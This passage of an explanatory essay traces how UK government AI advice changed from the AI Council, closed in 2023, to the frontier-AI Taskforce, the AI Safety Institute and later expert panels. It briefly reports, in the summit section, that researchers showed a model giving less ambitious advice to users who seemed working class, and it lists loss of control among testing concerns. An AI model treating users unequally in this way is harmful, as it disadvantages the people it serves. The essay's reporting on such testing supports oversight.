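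The panel first met on 2 March 2026, and GDS (2026) published a summary on 1 May. Some of the Council's minutes were published faster. The summary is five paragraphs long, has no attendance list or itemised agenda, and covers members' discussions only in general terms, such as the importance of "practical advice". As a formal record, it discloses less than the Council's minutes usually did.

The chair, Jeni Tennison, has disclosed more. In a June blog post for GDS (2026), written a week after the second meeting, Tennison said the panel was already advising on Gov Voice, a tool for AI-assisted public services, and on AI tutoring for school pupils. Tennison also wrote that public bodies often lack examples of questions answered well, which makes it hard to test whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. Tennison acknowledged the panel's limits, including that it can't certify that public bodies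 are using AI responsibly.

Readers can learn more about what the panel was finding from that post than they can about the Council from most of its minutes. However, such posts depend on the chair choosing to write them, and this one doesn't show whether either project changed because of the panel's advice. Tennison said the panel would produce an independent final report at the end of its first term. To make the panel's influence easier to trace than the Council's, that report would need to set out what the panel advised and what each project team then did.

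## Closure in 2023 and the turn to frontier AI safety

In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, the UK Government promised to "renew and strengthen" the Council's role, and wrote that the Council would help hold ministers to account for the strategy's actions. The Council does not seem to have gained new powers or a new remit before its last meeting in June 2023, and it did not publish an assessment of the strategy's progress.

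In the March 2023 white paper, ministers said they would "review the role of the AI Council" and consider how best to get expert help with the new regulatory framework. ChatGPT's release four months earlier had drawn wide press attention to large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. In April the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team with an initial £100 million to work on this kind of AI.

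On 13 June, Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a joint report on AI policy, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). The report recommended dissolving the Council and giving priority to advice from leading global technology companies. It also called for the head of the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister.

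The Council met for the last time eight days later. An official described plans for a "more flexible structure", in which individual experts would advise DSIT on particular issues, and said Council members would be invited to take part. According to the minutes, members wanted the new arrangement to provide "critical challenge" and a range of viewpoints. They then discussed AI safety research, and said the UK should try to influence AI technologies before companies released them. The government announced the Council's closure on 7 July.

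### The official explanation

The UK government said that members' terms, which lasted up to three years, were coming to an end. That explains why members might leave, but not why ministers did not replace any of them.

It doesn't fit the dates very well either. Of the 19 people on the final list, 17 had joined in May 2019, so their first three years ended in May 2022, but they stayed for another year. The UK government's usual limit of two terms would have allowed most of them to continue until 2025.

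More convincingly, ministers also said that DSIT wanted advice on a wider range of subjects. In October 2023 Scully told Parliament that the aim was to "expand the diversity of input on policy issues". A member of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board told The Record that officials had announced around August that they would wind up that board too, and consult individuals from a "pool of experts" instead. Neil Lawrence, who sat on both bodies, said nobody had discussed it with him first. The Council's closure therefore looks like part of a general change in how DSIT took advice, though ministers may also have thought the Council had run its course.

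The Blair–Hague report came out shortly before the last meeting and may have made the decision to close the council easier, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Ministers had announced their review in March, and by 21 June officials already had a replacement in mind. Ministers also didn't follow all of the report's recommendations. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's work on AI, but the government continued to fund the institute.

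### The promised group of advisers

The new group was slow to appear. On 17 October 2023 Wendy Hall told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that she had received a letter about a pool of experts but had heard nothing since the summer (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Nine days later Scully told Parliament that DSIT "will be establishing" the group.

The closest match to the Council is the DSIT College of Experts, which the department formally launched on 18 June 2026, almost three years after the Council last met. An earlier, smaller version may have existed, since DSIT said in one job advertisement that it was "expanding" the College. According to King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin appointed to DSIT College of Experts* (2026), the College has 71 members, chosen from nearly 1,200 applicants. They volunteer up to five days a year for anything from a short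 conversation to a workshop or peer review.

That comes to up to 355 days a year, compared with roughly 160 for a council of 20 people giving two days a quarter. But the College covers all of DSIT's work, including quantum technology and life sciences, so only part of that time goes to AI. Officials also seem to consult its members separately or in small groups, whereas the Council could agree a common position and press it on ministers.

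Hall had anticipated this difference in 2023. She thought a pool of experts was "a reasonable model", but preferred a group that officials would "get to know" over about three years. A standing group can remember its earlier advice and ask what happened as a result. But officials can become too close to a small group, and an open competition gives people outside the usual circle a better chance.

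### Whether advisers missed large language models

Macon-Cooney and colleagues had a harsher reason for closing the Council. They wrote that official advisers had failed to notice LLMs, or the "transformer" design behind them, "until ChatGPT was headline news". They were criticising British institutions in general, but the Council was the government's main committee of AI experts.

Its published work largely supports them. The Roadmap proposed research on safe and explainable AI but mentioned neither LLMs nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about seven months earlier. Even the minutes of the June 2023 discussion of AI safety research do not mention language models.

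The criticism is less fair to the government's own strategy, which Macon-Cooney and colleagues included among those with "little to no mention" of AGI or LLMs. The government wrote in it that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI that does not act in line with human intentions. It also asked the Office for AI to coordinate assessments of long-term risks, and planned to work with defence and security experts on preventing catastrophes. These passages are a small part of the strategy, but ministers published them more than a year before ChatGPT was released. There is no evidence that they came from the Council.

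The best evidence in the Council's defence is a private letter that is not available outside government. Hall told the Lords committee that the Council had written to a minister, George Freeman as she recalled, about the arrival of LLMs and what they would mean. She said that people around the Council's table "knew that this stuff was coming" and had plans for a British capability before ChatGPT emerged. Freeman was science minister both before and after ChatGPT's release, so his name does not show whether the letter came before it.

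Lawrence's account gives her some support. In September 2023, he said he had first tried to advise on the subject "way back" in September, presumably 2022, and had suggested working with Canada and other intelligence allies. His remarks are in another volume of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

Some members probably saw LLMs coming, but the Council never warned the public about them. Macon-Cooney and colleagues credited company figures with having "privately warned of major risks", but could not have known whether the Council had done the same. Publishing the letter would help settle whether it had.

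At a hearing in autumn 2023, Hall, by then a former member of the council, urged the government to consider developing a British LLM. Without one, she said, the security agencies and the health service would have to buy American systems, as they already did for cloud computing. Jeremy Silver, who ran the innovation agency Digital Catapult, was more doubtful. He told the hearing that Norway had used all its academic computing power for three months to build the first version of its own model. American companies had neglected Norwegian, which gave Norway a reason to build a model that did not apply to English.

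Hall was sure that AI would not wipe out humanity "in our lifetimes", though she gave no argument for this. She was more concerned about facial recognition, which the government had still not regulated, and about deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people). Lawrence worried about large companies using safety concerns to shape the rules in their favour.

### Advising and testing

The Taskforce was a very different body from the Council. By September 2023 the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, where "frontier AI" meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

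| | AI Council | Taskforce and Institute in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Advise on AI policy in general and promote adoption | Assess the safety of the most capable models |
| Money | No budget in its terms of reference | £100 million over two years, with a promise to continue at that level until the end of the decade |
| People | About 20 part-time volunteers | 10 specialist researchers after 11 weeks, with more to come |
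| Method | Meetings, reports and private advice | Tests on AI models |
| Main concerns | Skills, investment, data and public trust | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, with some work on bias |
| Expertise | Companies, universities and public bodies | AI companies, universities and the security services |

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the Taskforce, told the Communications and Digital Committee that companies should not be "marking their own homework" on safety. He said that DSIT had one researcher with a background in machine learning when he arrived. Within 11 weeks he had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience in frontier AI.

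Two others made the case for a testing body to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for that autumn's AI summit, said that companies did not know enough about the most serious security threats to test for them properly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, but Clifford expected competition to make such delays harder to sustain. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, added that methods for testing AI were still new, so there was a strong case for public funding to develop them.

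These are good reasons to have the Institute, since a committee that met every few months could not have tested a model, however well it chose its members. But they don't justify closing the Council, which did a different job and cost little. The government said the wider group of advisers would "complement" the Taskforce, so it evidently thought it needed both.

The Institute also began with some of the Council's weaknesses. It had no legal power to demand access to models. Nine AI companies agreed in November 2023 to testing before release, but Clifford acknowledged that they could "renege and walk away". For most purposes the Institute was to test the versions of models that the public would use, without full access to the underlying systems.

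Conflicts of interest came up again. Hogarth, who was unpaid, had invested in AI companies. He said he had gone through every investment with DSIT's top civil servant and was selling those that posed a problem. The public could learn more about his interests than about those of Council members, although in September 2023 the committee's chair did not know whether DSIT had published the details.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues reasonably argued that much of the best knowledge of frontier AI was inside a few companies. But in the same report they warned that such companies could become more powerful than the state, and that government needed experts without conflicts of interest. Taking more advice from those companies would do little to meet that need. Hiring their researchers into government, as Hogarth did, was a better answer, provided they stayed long enough and were independent enough.

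### What the new focus left out

Hall complained mainly that the government had stopped paying attention to everything else. She told peers that, with the Council gone, she could not say "whether there is a functioning AI strategy", and that the country was "slipping" on skills, education and adoption. She thought the Taskforce should stick to its task, and she wanted a new AI council with a wider remit, and possibly different members, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

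Hall, a founding member, admitted her attachment to the Council. Her statistical evidence was thin. She noted that the UK had fallen from third to fourth in an international AI index, behind Singapore, but a country can drop a place because another has improved. She also said that research funding and doctoral training had continued.

Other witnesses gave her firmer support. Silver said officials had left other AI work to help prepare the summit. In the Commons, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, complained that public bodies had filed only six reports under the standard for disclosing their use of algorithms. Much of that delay predated the Taskforce, so the new focus on frontier AI can't have been the only cause, but there was no longer a general AI council to ask ministers about it.

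Members of the Lords committee saw a similar gap in the Taskforce itself. Dina Harding pointed out that its advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from a civil society organisation. Hogarth called this a "sequencing challenge", and said he had put national security first because the possible harm was so large. Lawrence, who supported the Taskforce, said the drawback of this approach was that a central team can learn a technology quickly but struggles to spread what it knows to the rest of an organisation. The government would need that wider knowledge for hospitals and councils to use AI well.

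In October 2024 Hall made a different complaint, about a "tech bro takeover" of AI policy. According to UKTN's *AI policymaking captured by ‘tech bro takeover’, Professor Dame Wendy Hall warns* (2024), nine of the Council's 19 members were women, including the chair, whereas the Institute's chair, director and three research directors were all men. These figures compare a committee of advisers with five senior posts. The Taskforce's advisory board is a closer match for the Council, and in 2023 it included at least two women: Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor. Hall's complaint is therefore better supported for the new body's leadership than for its advisers.

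### The Bletchley Park summit

The government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also commissioned a scientific report, to be chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Clifford thought the summit's biggest achievement was getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

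More than 100 civil society groups had already called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. They said that large technology companies dominated the event and that the agenda focused on remote dangers when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. Lawrence and Tabitha Goldstaub, the Council's former chair, both signed the letter.

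Mian told MPs that critics had "massively oversold" the divide between present and future risks. Clifford said that researchers had shown delegates a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class, which answers the claim that the summit ignored everyday harms. Critics had also complained about who was invited. The government had invited some civil society groups and published their names, but the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which helped to coordinate the letter, said the government had left unions out.

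The Council never had a member from a trade union either, so Goldstaub and Lawrence were backing a broader range of voices than their own committee had included.

### The return of growth policy

The neglect that Hall described ended in July 2024, when a new Labour government commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In the terms of reference, the government asked for ways to "enhance growth and productivity" and encourage adoption of AI. Clifford, who had made the case for safety testing in 2023, led the work. Ministers published the plan in January 2025 and, by their own count, had completed about three-quarters of it a year later.

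This was much closer to the Roadmap's agenda than to the Taskforce's. Ministers developed this approach without a standing council, by asking one adviser to interview experts and write a plan. In *The New AI Action Plan* (2025), Blair and Hague welcomed the plan. Their 2023 report had also called for more investment and training, so they had objected to the Council's advice, not to its interest in growth.

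In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million government scheme to put more money into British AI companies. In her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, she argued that safety and security were not there "to stifle innovation or speed".

The Institute has also continued to test the most powerful models before release, looking for weaknesses before companies and public services come to depend on them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Such access, which the Council never had, gives the government knowledge it could not have got from a committee.

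On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would seek an international agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which peers had asked for in 2020.

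However, a Cabinet committee consists of ministers, and the government does not appear to have replaced the Council with another general committee of outside AI experts. Instead, it has several narrower arrangements. The Responsible AI Advisory Panel covers the public sector. Under the UK government's *AI Energy Council terms of reference*, volunteers advise on AI and energy for 12 months before a review. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* describes a similar voluntary role in finance, which ministers gave to two people from January to September 2026, with a possible extension.

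Specialists like these can give more detailed advice than the Council could in a short meeting with a crowded agenda. But none of them has the job of comparing the government's spending on safety, skills and investment, or of telling ministers in public that they have the balance wrong. The Council could do this but seldom did so publicly after the Roadmap.
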